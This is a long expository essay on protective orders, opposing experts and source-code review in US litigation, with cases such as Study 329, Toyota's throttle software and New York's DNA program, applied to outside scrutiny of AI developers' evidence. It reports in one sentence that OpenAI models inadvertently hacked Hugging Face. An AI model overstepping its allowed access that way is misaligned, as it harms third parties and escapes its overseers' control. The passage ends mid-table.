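# How opposing experts get access to confidential and hazardous evidence, and whether the same methods could open AI developers' evidence to challenge

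## Why do challengers need secret evidence, and what can go wrong when they get it?

Companies and government agencies often support safety claims with unpublished evidence. A drug maker has patient records, a nuclear plant operator has details of how guards protect the site, and an artificial intelligence (AI) developer has test results for an unreleased model. They may have good reason to withhold this evidence, because it can contain trade secrets, private data or information that would help an attacker. But people who doubt a safety claim then have little evidence with which to challenge it.

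Courts, regulators and governments faced the problem of letting challengers see secret evidence long before AI companies did. Courts issue protective orders that let named people see the evidence under set conditions, with penalties for breaking them. The US nuclear regulator runs background checks on people who ask for security details, and some governments let security-cleared lawyers attend closed hearings on behalf of an excluded party. AI developers now also base safety claims on undisclosed evidence, and it is still unclear whether these arrangements could let outsiders challenge that evidence without leaking it.

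The *holder* is the company or agency that has the secret evidence and relies on it in a dispute. The *challenger* is the party that disputes the holder's claim, together with its lawyers and experts. A challenger might be an injured customer, a residents' group opposing a license, or a state attorney general.

### Why a summary is not enough

Most of the existing methods developed in adversarial systems. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) describes the American version, in which two advocates present their parties' positions to an impartial judge or jury, who determines the truth and makes a binding decision. The judge does not usually look for evidence, so the system depends on each side to find the weak points in the other's case, and neither can do that without seeing the evidence behind it.

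Lawsuits therefore include discovery, the stage before trial in which each party can obtain evidence from the other. The US Supreme Court reasoned in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947) that litigation works properly only if both parties know all the relevant facts that either has gathered, so each may compel the other to hand them over. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in EDRM's *Rule 26*, the material must be relevant to a claim or defense, proportional to the needs of the case, and not privileged (as a client's exchanges with a lawyer usually are). A holder that fears disclosure can ask the court for a protective order. Outside a lawsuit or a licensing hearing, a critic generally has no comparable right and must rely on what the holder chooses to publish.

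The holder usually publishes a summary. Its author decides what to count, what to call it and what to leave out, and a reader with only the summary can check little beyond its internal consistency. In American evidence law, Rule 1006, in *Article X. Contents of Writings, Recordings, and Photographs (Rules 1001-1008)*, allows a party to use a summary or chart to prove what a mass of records contains, but the party must make the originals or duplicates available to the other parties. A similar principle applies to experts. In the U.S. Court of International Trade, for example, an expert's written report must normally set out the facts or data the expert considered, as well as the opinions.

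Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil) in 275 adolescents, shows how much a summary can differ from its data. The drug's maker, now GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), ran the trial in the 1990s, and in 2001 Keller and colleagues reported in a journal article that the drug was safe and effective. In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalyzed the trial and concluded that the drug was neither. Scores on the main depression scale had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine and by 9.1 on placebo. That difference was smaller than the 4 points that the trial's protocol had set as the minimum that would matter to patients.

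Checking the part of that conclusion about harms required more access than checking the part about effectiveness. On effectiveness, Le Noury and colleagues found no discrepancy between their calculations and those in the company's long internal report. But the only significant results in the journal article came from four outcome measures that the protocol had never mentioned. A careful reader with the protocol and the internal report could have caught this. On harms, the company had coded suicidal events as "emotional lability", and some adverse events on the patients' original forms were missing from the internal report's listings. The reanalysts found these problems only because GSK, after negotiation, let them read the forms. In the paroxetine group they counted 23 additional events, 12 of them psychiatric.

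Study 329 does not seem to have been an isolated case. *Duty to Warn* describes a review by Hughes and colleagues, which compared drug firms' online trial registries with the journal articles on the same 142 trials of psychiatric drugs. The articles omitted 62.3% of the deaths and 53.3% of the suicides that the registries recorded.

### Opposing experts and outside reviewers

The reanalysis team was not neutral, and it disclosed this. One member had testified for plaintiffs in paroxetine lawsuits, and a law firm had paid another to analyze GSK's documents for a class action over the same trial. In those lawsuits they were *opposing experts*, specialists whom a challenger hires to examine the holder's evidence.

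Experiments suggest that the side that hires an expert influences the expert's work. Neal describes one by Murrie and colleagues, who gave forensic specialists identical case material and varied only which side had supposedly hired them. Specialists who thought they were working for the prosecution gave offenders higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defense, and some of the gaps were large (up to 0.85 standard deviations). Experts' choices about which side to work for may add to this bias. In Neal's own survey of 206 forensic psychologists, 18 would take death-penalty cases from the defense but not from the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, report a more recent experiment in which 159 people with relevant training assessed the credibility of an abuse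 allegation. The hiring side did not significantly affect their overall ratings, though it did affect which pieces of evidence they stressed.

This kind of slant is hard to spot from an expert's report alone, but much easier for someone who has the same file. The holder's experts are presumably as prone to it as the challenger's. That is arguably a better reason to give challengers access than any claim that opposing experts are fair-minded.

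An *outside reviewer* belongs to neither side and gets access because the holder or a government allows it. Much depends on who picks and pays the reviewer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants hired their own pollution auditors. Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, paid a flat fee from a central pool, had a technical agency re-measure a sample of the readings and, in the second year, tied pay to accuracy. Auditors working on those terms were 80% less likely to file a false pass, and the plants polluted less. The researchers introduced the changes together, so their separate effects are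 unknown, and pollution readings differ considerably from AI safety tests. But many of the same auditors worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully under the reformed one.

AI developers' outside reviewers work on terms closer to the unreformed ones. Developers usually grant access to non-public material through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). Even a scrupulous reviewer has no duty under this arrangement to pursue a challenger's particular objection.

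### Three harms and three ways out

*Commercial loss* is the easiest harm from disclosure for a court to remedy, because money can compensate for it. Suppose an expert passes a battery maker's recipe to a rival, which then takes a tenth of the maker's sales. The maker can sue, accountants can roughly estimate the lost profit, and the court can order the expert and the rival to pay it.

*Loss of privacy* is harder to repair. If a patient's psychiatric record reaches an employer, damages may help, but the employer will still know what the record says. The patient is also often not a party to the dispute, and so has no lawyer to represent them when the holder and the challenger agree on who may read what.

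When a leak creates *danger to the public*, making the leaker pay afterwards achieves almost nothing. On December 5, 2026, the AI developers Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but they have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to unaffected standards in the first half of 2027. If someone with access leaked a working method before then, a court could bankrupt that person, but everyone who had copied the method would still have it.

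Not all cryptographic findings carry this danger. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) publicly described two new attacks, one on a signature scheme called HAWK and one on a deliberately weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in production. The harm depends on what a document would let its reader do, so someone has to judge each document separately, and in most disputes the holder does so first.

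Secrets also leak in different ways. One is *deliberate copying*, as when an expert photographs a screen or sends a file to a journalist or a competitor. Another is *carelessness*, as when a lawyer attaches the wrong exhibit to a public filing or blacks out a paragraph so badly that anyone can recover the text underneath. A third is *use of what a person remembers*. For example, an engineer who has studied a holder's designs for a lawsuit goes back to work for a rival and steers the team away from a dead end that the holder spent years discovering. The engineer may do this in good faith, without noticing where the idea came from.

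Precautions against one of these routes can be useless against another. Locked rooms and disabled ports make copying difficult, and training and second checks reduce careless mistakes, but none of these stops people from using what they remember. The holder's only real protection against that is to control who sees the evidence and what work they take on afterwards. Penalties are also weakest here, because it is very hard to prove that somebody used something they remembered.

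### What a challenger would want from an AI developer

Brundage and colleagues argue that public information about AI systems rarely shows the exact conditions of a safety test or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. To go beyond public information, a challenger would ask for three kinds of evidence.

*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. With them, a challenger could run its own tests on the disputed model, including tests with the developer's filters switched off, instead of relying on the developer's scores. But anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a leak could cause commercial loss and, if the model is capable enough, endanger the public. Because nobody can memorize billions of numbers, the leak risks to worry about are copying and careless storage.

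*Logs* are stored records of what users or staff asked an AI system and what it did. A challenger would want them in order to establish what happened in an incident and when the developer could have known about it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later reported that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A challenger could use logs to work out how much sooner, which a company's own report cannot settle. Logs may also contain the private conversations of people not involved in the dispute, so privacy is the main worry.

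*Weapons-relevant results* are test findings whose details could help someone build a weapon or mount an attack. A challenger would want the test tasks, the model's full answers and the grading, to check whether the developer had understated a danger or overstated a safeguard. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). It said it would release the model broadly but initially limit its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. An outsider cannot tell from such an announcement how good the restrictions are.

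The best evidence for a weapons-relevant claim may itself be dangerous. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a commentary on the July cryptography findings, points out that a complete attack is extremely easy to verify, because the finder can send the code and anyone can check that it recovers the keys. For the December findings, sending such code could mean handing out the attack. Outsiders instead had to rely on official statements, which conflicted. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) recounts that on December 2 three federal bodies, among them the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat, while a notice from the NSA alone described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that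 the conflicting warnings rattled markets. What reviewers remember matters far more for this material than for model weights, because the core of an attack may be an idea that a specialist can remember after one reading.

### Four tests for any arrangement

We can compare arrangements as different as a court order and a security clearance by asking four questions about each, and try the questions out on Study 329.

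Challengers can be given access to evidence and still not see enough of it. GSK gave the team access to all 275 patient files, about 77,000 pages, but only through a remote desktop. This was so slow that in effect one person had to do the reading, and the team read 93 files. At least 1,000 pages were missing from those 93 files.

*Does the secret stay secret?* GSK removed patients' identities from the forms and gave the team access through a remote desktop on a controlled system instead of sending out copies. This protected the patients, but the remote desktop was also why the team read only a third of the files. Security measures often make adequate access harder in this way.

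Le Noury and colleagues were free to publish their conclusions in a medical journal and put detailed data tables in a public repository. Many challengers can disclose far less of what they find. Some security-cleared lawyers, for example, are not allowed to discuss the secret evidence freely even with the person whose case they are arguing.

*Can the finding change the decision?* Even a challenger who sees all the evidence, leaks none of it and speaks openly may find that no one has to act on the result, whether the decision is a verdict, a license or the release of an AI model. GSK stood by the 2001 article as an accurate reflection of its authors' honestly held views. The journal that published it did not attach a formal expression of concern until 2025, ten years after the reanalysis. By then a critic had gone to court, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns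 expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). Gizmodo's *Judge kills lawsuit against infamous study that might have increased teen suicides* reports that a judge has since thrown out that lawsuit.

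## How does an attorneys'-eyes-only order work?

In US federal lawsuits, Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge issue a protective order, which can bar disclosure of a trade secret or other confidential commercial information, or let the other side see it only in a specified way. The holder of the information must show good cause. In *Adobe Systems Incorporated v. Davachi* (2011), a judge in the Northern District of California, the federal trial court that covers Silicon Valley, took this to mean a particular and specific need for the order. Without an order, a party may use the documents it receives for any purpose, including competing with the company that handed them over, according to *The Attorneys' Eyes Only Designation and Other Disclosure Restrictions*, a guide to trade secret cases by the law firm FBT Gibbons.

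The parties often agree on terms and ask the judge to sign them. The Northern District of California, the court in Silicon Valley, publishes two models they can start from. Its *Model Stipulated Protective Order* is for ordinary cases and has a single grade of protected material. The challenger's employees may read that material if they need to for the case, and the challenger does not have to tell the holder which experts will see it. The court's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*, which also covers trade secrets, is much stricter. It adds an attorneys'-eyes-only grade and an optional one for source code, the human-readable text of a computer program. Parties sometimes argue over which model to start from, as they did in *Doe v. Kaiser Found. Health Plan* in the same court.

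### Three grades of secrecy

The stricter model sorts evidence into the three grades below. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes the same grades in a guide for judges.

| Grade | What belongs in it | Who may see it on the challenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Anything that qualifies for protection under Rule 26(c) | Outside lawyers, experts, and the challenger's own officers, employees and in-house lawyers |
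| Attorneys' eyes only | Material whose disclosure to another party would create a substantial risk of serious harm that no milder measure could avoid | Outside lawyers, approved experts and, if the parties choose, in-house lawyers with no part in competitive decisions |
| Source code (optional) | Code, formulas, engineering specifications and schematics that carry the same risk | Outside lawyers and approved experts |

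The name of the middle grade is slightly misleading, because experts, the judge, court reporters, and anyone who originally wrote or received the document may see the material as well as attorneys. All of them may use it only for that lawsuit.

The holder decides which grade each document gets. Under the model order, it must mark every protected page, but if only part of a page qualifies, it must mark only that part. The order forbids mass or routine marking, and a judge can punish it. Protection also covers copies, excerpts and summaries, and any testimony or conversation that might reveal the contents. It does not cover information that was already public or lawfully known to the challenger.

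Holders still have good reason to mark too many documents, because adding a stamp takes little effort and leaving one off could let a rival see a document. Schulman's *Source Code Protective Orders, From the Perspective of a Source Code Examiner* shows how far this can go with the example of a patent suit, Bedrock Computer Technologies v. Google. Court staff cleared the courtroom whenever the lawyers showed the code, although it came from the publicly available Linux system, with some modifications by Google.

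Anyone, including a person outside the lawsuit, may contest a marking at any time. The objector sends written notice that identifies each contested marking and gives the reason for contesting it. Within 14 days, the two sides must start discussing the objection by voice, not by letter or email. If they cannot agree, the holder must ask the judge to keep the marking within 21 days of the notice or within 14 days after both sides agree that talks have failed, whichever comes first. The holder must persuade the judge that the marking is justified, and loses the marking if it misses the deadline. Everyone must treat the material as marked until the judge rules.

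### Why the client may not look

The distinction between lawyers who may see the most sensitive material and those who may not comes from *U.S. Steel Corporation v. The United States* (1984), a decision of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent and international trade cases. U.S. Steel wanted its in-house lawyers to read confidential information in a dispute over imported steel, but the trial judge refused. He accepted that these lawyers took no part in competitive decisions, but he thought they might later move to other jobs in the company. The information filled several volumes that mixed secret and ordinary material, and he believed nobody could mentally separate the two over a long working relationship. He recognized that the same was true of outside lawyers, but excluding them too would have made adversarial proceedings impossible.

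The appeals court vacated his order. It pointed out that some outside lawyers sit on their clients' boards, and that in-house lawyers answer to the same professional rules and face the same sanctions as outside lawyers. A judge must therefore look at what each lawyer does, especially whether the lawyer takes part in "competitive decisionmaking". The court defined this as advising on or participating in client decisions, such as pricing or product design, that are made in light of similar information about a competitor. It left judges free to refuse access to everyone if no order could keep the information safe.

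Judge Nichols dissented. He expected inquiries into individual lawyers to make lawsuits longer and more expensive, and to degenerate into attacks on particular lawyers' ability to resist pressure from their employers. One alternative he suggested was a court-appointed expert, acceptable to both sides, who would read the documents and tell the judge what they revealed without giving away the secrets. This would avoid the risk of a lawyer disclosing the secrets deliberately or by accident, but the challenger would again have only a summary to argue with.

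The Ninth Circuit's *Brown Bag Software v. Symantec Corp* (1992) dealt with whether a company's in-house lawyer could read its opponent's restricted material. Brown Bag had bought an outlining program from its designer, John Friend, who then sold a different one to Symantec. Brown Bag sued Friend and Symantec for copyright infringement, and the parties agreed to restrict Symantec's source code, development plans and list of test users to attorneys' eyes only. Brown Bag's outside lawyers then withdrew, leaving the case to a newly hired in-house lawyer. After a hearing, a magistrate judge ruled that this lawyer could not read the restricted material. Brown Bag would have to hire an independent consultant to review it, and could then ask the court for individual items the consultant thought the lawyer needed.

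The appeals court upheld the restriction after weighing the risk that Symantec's secrets would leak inadvertently against the risk that protecting them would damage Brown Bag's case. Its reasoning applied even to an honest lawyer. The court wrote that a lawyer cannot "lock-up trade secrets in his mind", and that one who works for a competitor may have to either refuse the employer legal advice or reveal what the documents contained.

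In *Adobe v. Davachi*, the Northern District of California applied this concern beyond competitors. Adobe was suing people who sold its software on eBay, and had handed control of the lawsuit to a trade association that fights software piracy. Adobe wanted the association's chief litigation lawyer to see the sellers' sales and customer records. The judge found nothing to suggest that the association competed with the sellers or helped make Adobe's product decisions. But the association's 23 other members might bring their own suits against the same sellers, and the lawyer could not forget what he had read. The judge refused him access, partly because Adobe had not explained why competent outside lawyers would not be enough. A campaign group that repeatedly sues the same industry could expect a similar objection.

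Holders' argument for this restriction is strongest when the challenger is a direct rival, which could immediately use what it learns. It is weaker against, say, an injured customer who will never design a product. The stricter model still bars such a client from seeing attorneys'-eyes-only material unless the holder consents, the judge orders otherwise or the marking is removed.

### How the holder vets an opposing expert

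Before seeing protected material, an expert signs a one-page undertaking under penalty of perjury. The expert declares that they have read the whole order, agrees to obey it, and acknowledges that the court could punish a breach as contempt. The expert also accepts the court's jurisdiction, even after the lawsuit ends, and appoints someone in California to receive legal papers. A holder that suspects a breach can therefore return to the same court, wherever the expert lives.

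For the two higher grades, the challenger must also propose the expert to the holder in writing. The Northern District of California lists what the request must contain:

- the general categories of secret material that the expert would see
- the expert's full name, home city and state, résumé and current employers
- everyone who has paid the expert for work in their field, or received professional services from them, in the past five years
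- every lawsuit in which the expert has given testimony in the past five years, including written reports.

If some of that work is itself confidential, the expert gives as much as they can.

The holder then has 14 days to object in writing, with detailed grounds. If it does not object, the challenger may show the expert the material. If it does, the two sides must talk within seven days. If they can't agree, the challenger has to file a motion that explains why the expert needs the material, assesses the risk of harm and suggests ways to reduce it. But the holder bears the burden of proving that the risk outweighs the challenger's need. An unsupported objection should therefore fail, but the challenger may still have to file a motion and wait however many weeks the judge takes to decide it.

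Holders want this check before disclosure because a list of the expert's past clients may be their only way to discover that the expert also advises a competitor.

### Inside the source-code room

Source code gets the tightest handling because a whole product can be copied onto a small drive in minutes. Under the model order, the holder puts the code on a computer with no connection to the internet or any other computer, in a secured room that is normally at its own lawyers' office. The holder must supply the code in a form the expert can reasonably read and search. The expert may visit during business hours or at other agreed times, and may not copy any code onto a device. The holder's staff may watch the expert, but only to prevent recording, copying or transmission.

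*Printing.* The challenger may request paper copies of limited portions that it reasonably needs for court filings, expert reports, depositions or trial, but not simply because paper is easier to read. The model order sets no maximum number of pages, though parties often add one. The holder numbers and labels each page, and the challenger must keep the pages in a locked area and may not scan or photograph them. If a lawyer uses the pages to question a witness, the holder collects them at the end of the day. These limits prevent an expert from removing the whole program through repeated printing.

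The challenger must keep a record of everyone who inspects the code, whether on screen or on paper. An optional term adds the dates and times of each inspection and the names of everyone who received a print-out. If code later turned up at a rival company, the holder could at least use the record to work out whom to ask about it.

*Notes.* The model order has no rule specifically for handwritten notes, although a note that copies or summarizes code counts as protected material. The parties have to work out any other rules on notes themselves. Schulman, who has examined code for lawsuits for about twenty years, reports that orders commonly ban laptops from the room, so experts have to take notes with pen and paper. Some orders let the holder of the code inspect or copy the expert's notes, and some forbid experts to quote any code in their reports. In a 2013 dispute between Apple and Samsung,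 a court did not let Apple's experts take away the output of a program that lists the differences between files. The court reasoned that if the lists were the experts' notes, they necessarily contained code.

These rules can make a simple task slow. To check whether a long function name comes from a public standard, an expert may have to write it down, walk to another room, type it into a search engine, and carry the results back. In copyright cases, an expert needs to compare two programs, but Schulman describes orders that keep them on separate, isolated computers in different cities. Experts also cannot load their own software onto the machine, so they depend on the tools their lawyers thought to negotiate for.

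Schulman accepts much of the holders' reasoning. For instance, searching the web for a fragment of code can reveal it to outsiders, which is largely why the computer is offline. But Schulman thinks holders sometimes insist on restrictions to raise the challenger's costs or merely to annoy, such as a lengthy sign-out procedure for every coffee break. Another such restriction is a ban on analyzing print-outs outside the room, for which Schulman can think of no legitimate purpose except perhaps to limit printing. As a professional code examiner, Schulman has an interest in easier access, but a lawyer who signs such terms without consulting an expert may find the examination they need nearly impossible.

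### After the expert has read the evidence

The stricter model includes an optional *prosecution bar* to limit how people use what they remember. In patent law, "prosecution" means drafting a patent application and seeing it through the patent office. Anyone who has seen material in either of the two higher grades may not do this work in the subject area the parties specify. The bar starts when the person first gets access and ends two years after the lawsuit ends. It does not stop them from helping a party challenge a patent before the patent office.

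Holders defend this restriction by arguing that a challenger's lawyer or expert could otherwise use their secrets against them. Written Description (2016), a blog on patent law, relays the argument that a person who both litigates and drafts patents for the same client may unknowingly write a competitor's secrets into a new application. If the patent office grants the application, the client gets an exclusive right over technology that the competitor developed.

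The Federal Circuit's *In re Deutsche Bank Trust Company Americas and Total Bank Solutions, LLC* (2010) set the test for such bars. A company called Island had sued Deutsche Bank over patents on deposit-sweep services and had 19 related applications pending. The bank wanted to bar anyone who read its sensitive documents from patent work in that area. A magistrate judge imposed the bar on Island's trial lawyers but exempted its lead counsel, Charles Macedo, and the bank appealed.

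The appeals court quoted an earlier ruling that it is "very difficult for the human mind to compartmentalize" what it has learned, however good the person's intentions. A promise to use documents only for the lawsuit might therefore not be enough. But the court declined to assume that every patent lawyer poses this danger. Someone who decides what an application should claim, or amends the claims later, has far more opportunity to use a rival's secrets than someone who files drawings or assigns staff to projects.

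Under the court's test, a holder that wants a bar must show that the information that triggers it, the activities it forbids, its duration and its subject matter reasonably reflect the risk. A party that wants an exemption for a particular lawyer must show that the lawyer's patent work is unlikely to involve competitive decisions related to the lawsuit. It must also show that losing the lawyer would hurt it more than an inadvertent use of the secrets would hurt the holder. The judges admitted that these harms would be hard to weigh, since a lawyer with long experience of a client's patents is both more valuable to the client and a greater risk to the holder. They sent the case back for evidence about the work Macedo did.

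The Federal Circuit also observed that financial data would not normally justify a bar, because it isn't relevant to a patent application. Under the standard wording of the Californian model, however, any attorneys'-eyes-only document triggers the bar, even a price list, unless the parties choose alternative wording, given in a footnote, under which only technical material and code trigger it.

A prosecution bar does not stop an expert from designing products for a rival. The model order guards against that mainly by excluding people who, when the challenger hires them, already expect to join a competitor. A footnote adds that the parties may restrict an expert from certain limited work until the lawsuit ends. Some holders have sought stricter terms. In BIAX v. Brother, one side tried to keep an opposing expert out of similar work for four years. Schulman objects that such terms would seriously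 shrink the supply of experts.

When the lawsuit and all appeals are over, the challenger has 60 days to return or destroy the protected material, including summaries, and to certify in writing that it has done so. Its lawyers may keep an archive of filings, transcripts, correspondence and expert reports, even if these contain protected material. The duty of confidentiality continues until the holder or a judge lifts it.

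### From hiring to the first day in the code room

Suppose a driver injured in a crash sues a carmaker over its braking software, and the parties have adopted the stricter model order, including its source-code terms. On Monday, March 1, 2027, the driver's lawyers hire an engineer. She has never worked for a carmaker, but two years ago she consulted for a firm that makes brake parts.

On Thursday, March 4, she signs the undertaking, and the lawyers send the carmaker her details and five-year history. The carmaker has until March 18 to object. If it does not object, she can enter the code room on Friday, March 19, as long as the computer is ready.

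But on March 18 the carmaker objects to her work for the parts firm, because the firm might pass on what she learns. The two sides have until March 25 to talk, and they settle the matter that day when she agrees to take no more work from the firm until the lawsuit ends. On Monday, March 29, four weeks after the lawyers hired her, she sits down at the computer. If the talks had failed, the lawyers would have had to file a motion, and the model sets no deadline for the judge's answer.

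She signs the log and leaves her laptop and phone outside, as a rule added by the parties requires. By the end of the day she has found the part of the program that controls when the car brakes, taken six pages of notes and listed 40 pages of code that she wants printed for her report. The carmaker can contest the number of pages under the same procedure and deadlines as a disputed marking, except that the Northern District of California requires the driver's lawyers, rather than the carmaker, to file the motion. They would have to file it within 21 days of the carmaker's notice and persuade the judge that the expert needs the pages.

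### What the challenger gives up

The engineer cannot tell the driver what she found in the code. As Schulman notes, a party may get only a redacted version of its own expert's report, or none at all. So when deciding whether to settle, the driver may have to rely on lawyers who cannot fully explain their advice. A corporate challenger also loses the help of its own engineers, who may know the technology better than any outsider it can hire.

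A party can normally keep secret the identity of consultants who will not testify, but vetting reveals their names and backgrounds to the holder. Holders can fairly answer that they cannot check experts for conflicts of interest without knowing who they are. As a compromise, a footnote in the model order allows an expert to remain anonymous if they are not a competitor's current officer, director or employee and do not expect to become one. The holder then has to take the challenger's word that the expert meets these conditions, and the footnote does not cover source code. Requests for print-outs also show the holder which parts of the code interest the expert, and Schulman points out that this tempts challengers to delay printing until the last possible moment.

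In a specialized field, the model order's most serious restriction may be its definition of an expert, which excludes anyone who has ever worked for either party or for a competitor of either. Holders can argue that former employees keep friends in the industry and often go back to it. But where a few companies employ most of the people who understand a technology, the rule could leave a challenger with only academics and generalists. According to Schulman, having read code in an earlier lawsuit can also count against an expert, so experience as an opposing expert may become a reason for exclusion. The challenger can ask the holder or the judge to make an exception, but it has to name the person it wants.

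## Do protective orders work in practice? What experts have found and what has leaked

A protective order works if the challenger's experts can find real faults in the holder's evidence without leaking it. Nobody appears to track how often experts find such faults, or how often evidence leaks, across US courts. Many lawsuits settle, and expert reports often stay sealed. The best evidence comes from a few lawsuits whose findings became public and from one federal agency that publishes an account of its own leaks.

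### Two reviews of Toyota's software

In 2007, Jean Bookout, aged 76, was leaving an Oklahoma freeway when the 2005 Toyota Camry she was driving sped down the ramp and crashed. The crash seriously injured her and killed her passenger, according to *Embedded Expert* (2013), an account of the trial that followed. Toyota said Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. She and her passenger's family blamed the software that controlled the throttle, which regulates how much air reaches the engine. Koopman (2014), a software-safety specialist who testified for them, cites 150 feet of skid marks as evidence that the throttle was open while she was braking.

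NASA had already examined Toyota's software as an outside reviewer. After many complaints about Toyotas that sped up on their own, the federal road-safety regulator asked NASA engineers to look for an electronic cause. They studied more than 280,000 lines of code and delivered their report, *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), in January of that year. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2011) announced that NASA had found no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations. The engineers were more careful, and wrote that a lack of proof did not mean the system could not cause such accelerations.

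Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consulting firm whose clients include plaintiffs' lawyers, complained that the regulator had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how it and NASA had reached their conclusions.

People who sued Toyota could get further, because their lawyers could demand the code itself. They hired Michael Barr, an engineer and specialist in the software built into machines. Barr (2013) writes in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* that from January 2012 he led a team of seven engineers in reviewing the code. According to his trial slides, the code covered models from about 2002 to 2010 and was kept in a secure room in Maryland, and he had to accept confidentiality agreements to review it. His report, finished in April 2013, ran to more than 750 pages.

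According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), Barr and Koopman told the jury that Toyota's software had more than 10,000 global variables. Many parts of a program can change a global variable, so a mistake in one part can cause errors in another. Koopman testified that this number alone made the software unsafe. The experts also said that Toyota's engineers had not reviewed one another's code and that the company had not checked the code on a second processor, made by its supplier Denso. Yet Toyota's executives had assured Congress and the regulator that the engine software could not be at fault.

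The engine computer divides its work among small programs called tasks, and Barr also testified that corrupted memory could stop one of them while the rest kept running. He thought Bookout's car had more likely than not accelerated because a particular task stopped. That task controlled the throttle, the cruise control and many other functions, but in court he could only call it "Task X" because its real name was secret. Barr also testified that NASA had wrongly believed the Camry's main memory had hardware protection against this kind of corruption. If he was right, the outside reviewers had relied on a false assumption that the opposing expert was able to correct.

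In October 2013 the jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled before the jurors decided whether to add punitive damages, and within weeks it began settlement talks over hundreds of similar claims.

The verdict does not settle what happened in the car, because the jurors only had to find the plaintiffs' account more likely than not, and a fault of the kind Barr described may leave no trace. NASA's engineers found no evidence that the software had caused such an event, while Barr found defects through which it could, so the two reviews do not strictly contradict each other. Another engineer, who studied the public trial materials and whose company has since worked for carmakers, has argued that the Task X theory does not withstand technical scrutiny. The order let Bookout's side win its case, but outsiders, including engineers and other Toyota owners, cannot resolve that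 argument because the public has only a redacted transcript and slides.

### New York City's DNA program

In *United States v. Johnson*, a federal gun case in New York, a similar review began in secret, but the code was eventually made public. The prosecution relied on the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a program that the city medical examiner's laboratory had written to interpret mixtures of several people's DNA. FST calculated a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as probable the DNA results are if the suspect contributed to the mixture as they are if an unrelated person contributed instead.

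The laboratory used FST in more than 1,300 criminal cases. For about five years, defense teams tried to have experts examine the code, but they failed even when they offered to accept a protective order. In 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the laboratory to give the code to Johnson's lawyers under a protective order, and they passed it to Nathaniel Adams, an engineer at a forensic consulting firm in Ohio.

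Adams found a function in FST that the laboratory had not disclosed. FST calculated a ratio at each of several locations in the DNA and multiplied the ratios together, but under certain conditions this function left a location out. Suppose the results at one location are ten times less probable if the suspect contributed than if they did not, so that its ratio is 0.1. Dropping that location makes the final figure ten times higher, and the jury never learns that part of the evidence favored the suspect. Dropping a location that pointed towards the suspect would lower the figure, so Adams's discovery did not by itself show that FST was biased. The laboratory maintained that the program was sound.

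Under the order, Adams and Johnson's lawyers could not share the details with the other defendants whose cases had involved FST. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, asked Caproni to lift the order. She did in October 2017, and ProPublica published the code. By then, publication could do the city little commercial harm, because it had replaced FST with another program for new cases at the start of that year.

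Once the code was public, researchers could measure the effect of the hidden function, which Adams had only been able to describe. In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019), Matthews, Adams and colleagues ran the program with and without the function on 439 samples from the laboratory's own validation study. The function dropped data in 104 of them, or 23.7%. For people whose DNA was not in a sample, it shifted results towards wrongly including them. Johnson's defense had needed the code for one case, but the fault may have affected hundreds of people, many of whom had probably never heard of the review.

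### Georgia's voting machines

Toyota's code and FST were secret for commercial reasons. In *Curling v. Raffensperger*, a lawsuit over Georgia's elections, the expert's finding was itself dangerous, like the cryptographic weaknesses AI developers are now withholding.

Voters and campaigners had been challenging Georgia's election technology since 2017. By 2020 they were challenging the ImageCast X, a Dominion touchscreen machine that the state required in-person voters to use. A voter chooses candidates on the screen, and the machine prints a ballot that shows the choices in words and in a square barcode. The scanner counts the votes from the barcode, which voters can't read.

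In September 2020 the court let the plaintiffs test one of the machines, under a protective order and continuous video monitoring. Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and Drew Springall of Auburn University received a touchscreen machine and a scanner, both set up as for a real Georgia election, along with the access cards and passwords that poll workers use. They then took the role of an attacker and worked for about 12 person-weeks (Halderman 2023).

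They found weaknesses in almost every part of the machine that an attacker could reach. Before an election, workers use a county's central computer to prepare a file that describes the ballot, then carry it to each machine on a USB stick. An attacker who altered this file in the right way could install malicious software on every machine in the county without touching any of them. The software could change the barcode alone or both the barcode and the words. Halderman knew of no evidence that anyone had used the flaws to change votes in an election.

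Over the next two years, the findings reached different people at very different times:

| Date | Event | Who gained access to the findings |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2021 | Halderman files a 96-page report under seal | The judge and lawyers for Georgia's secretary of state |
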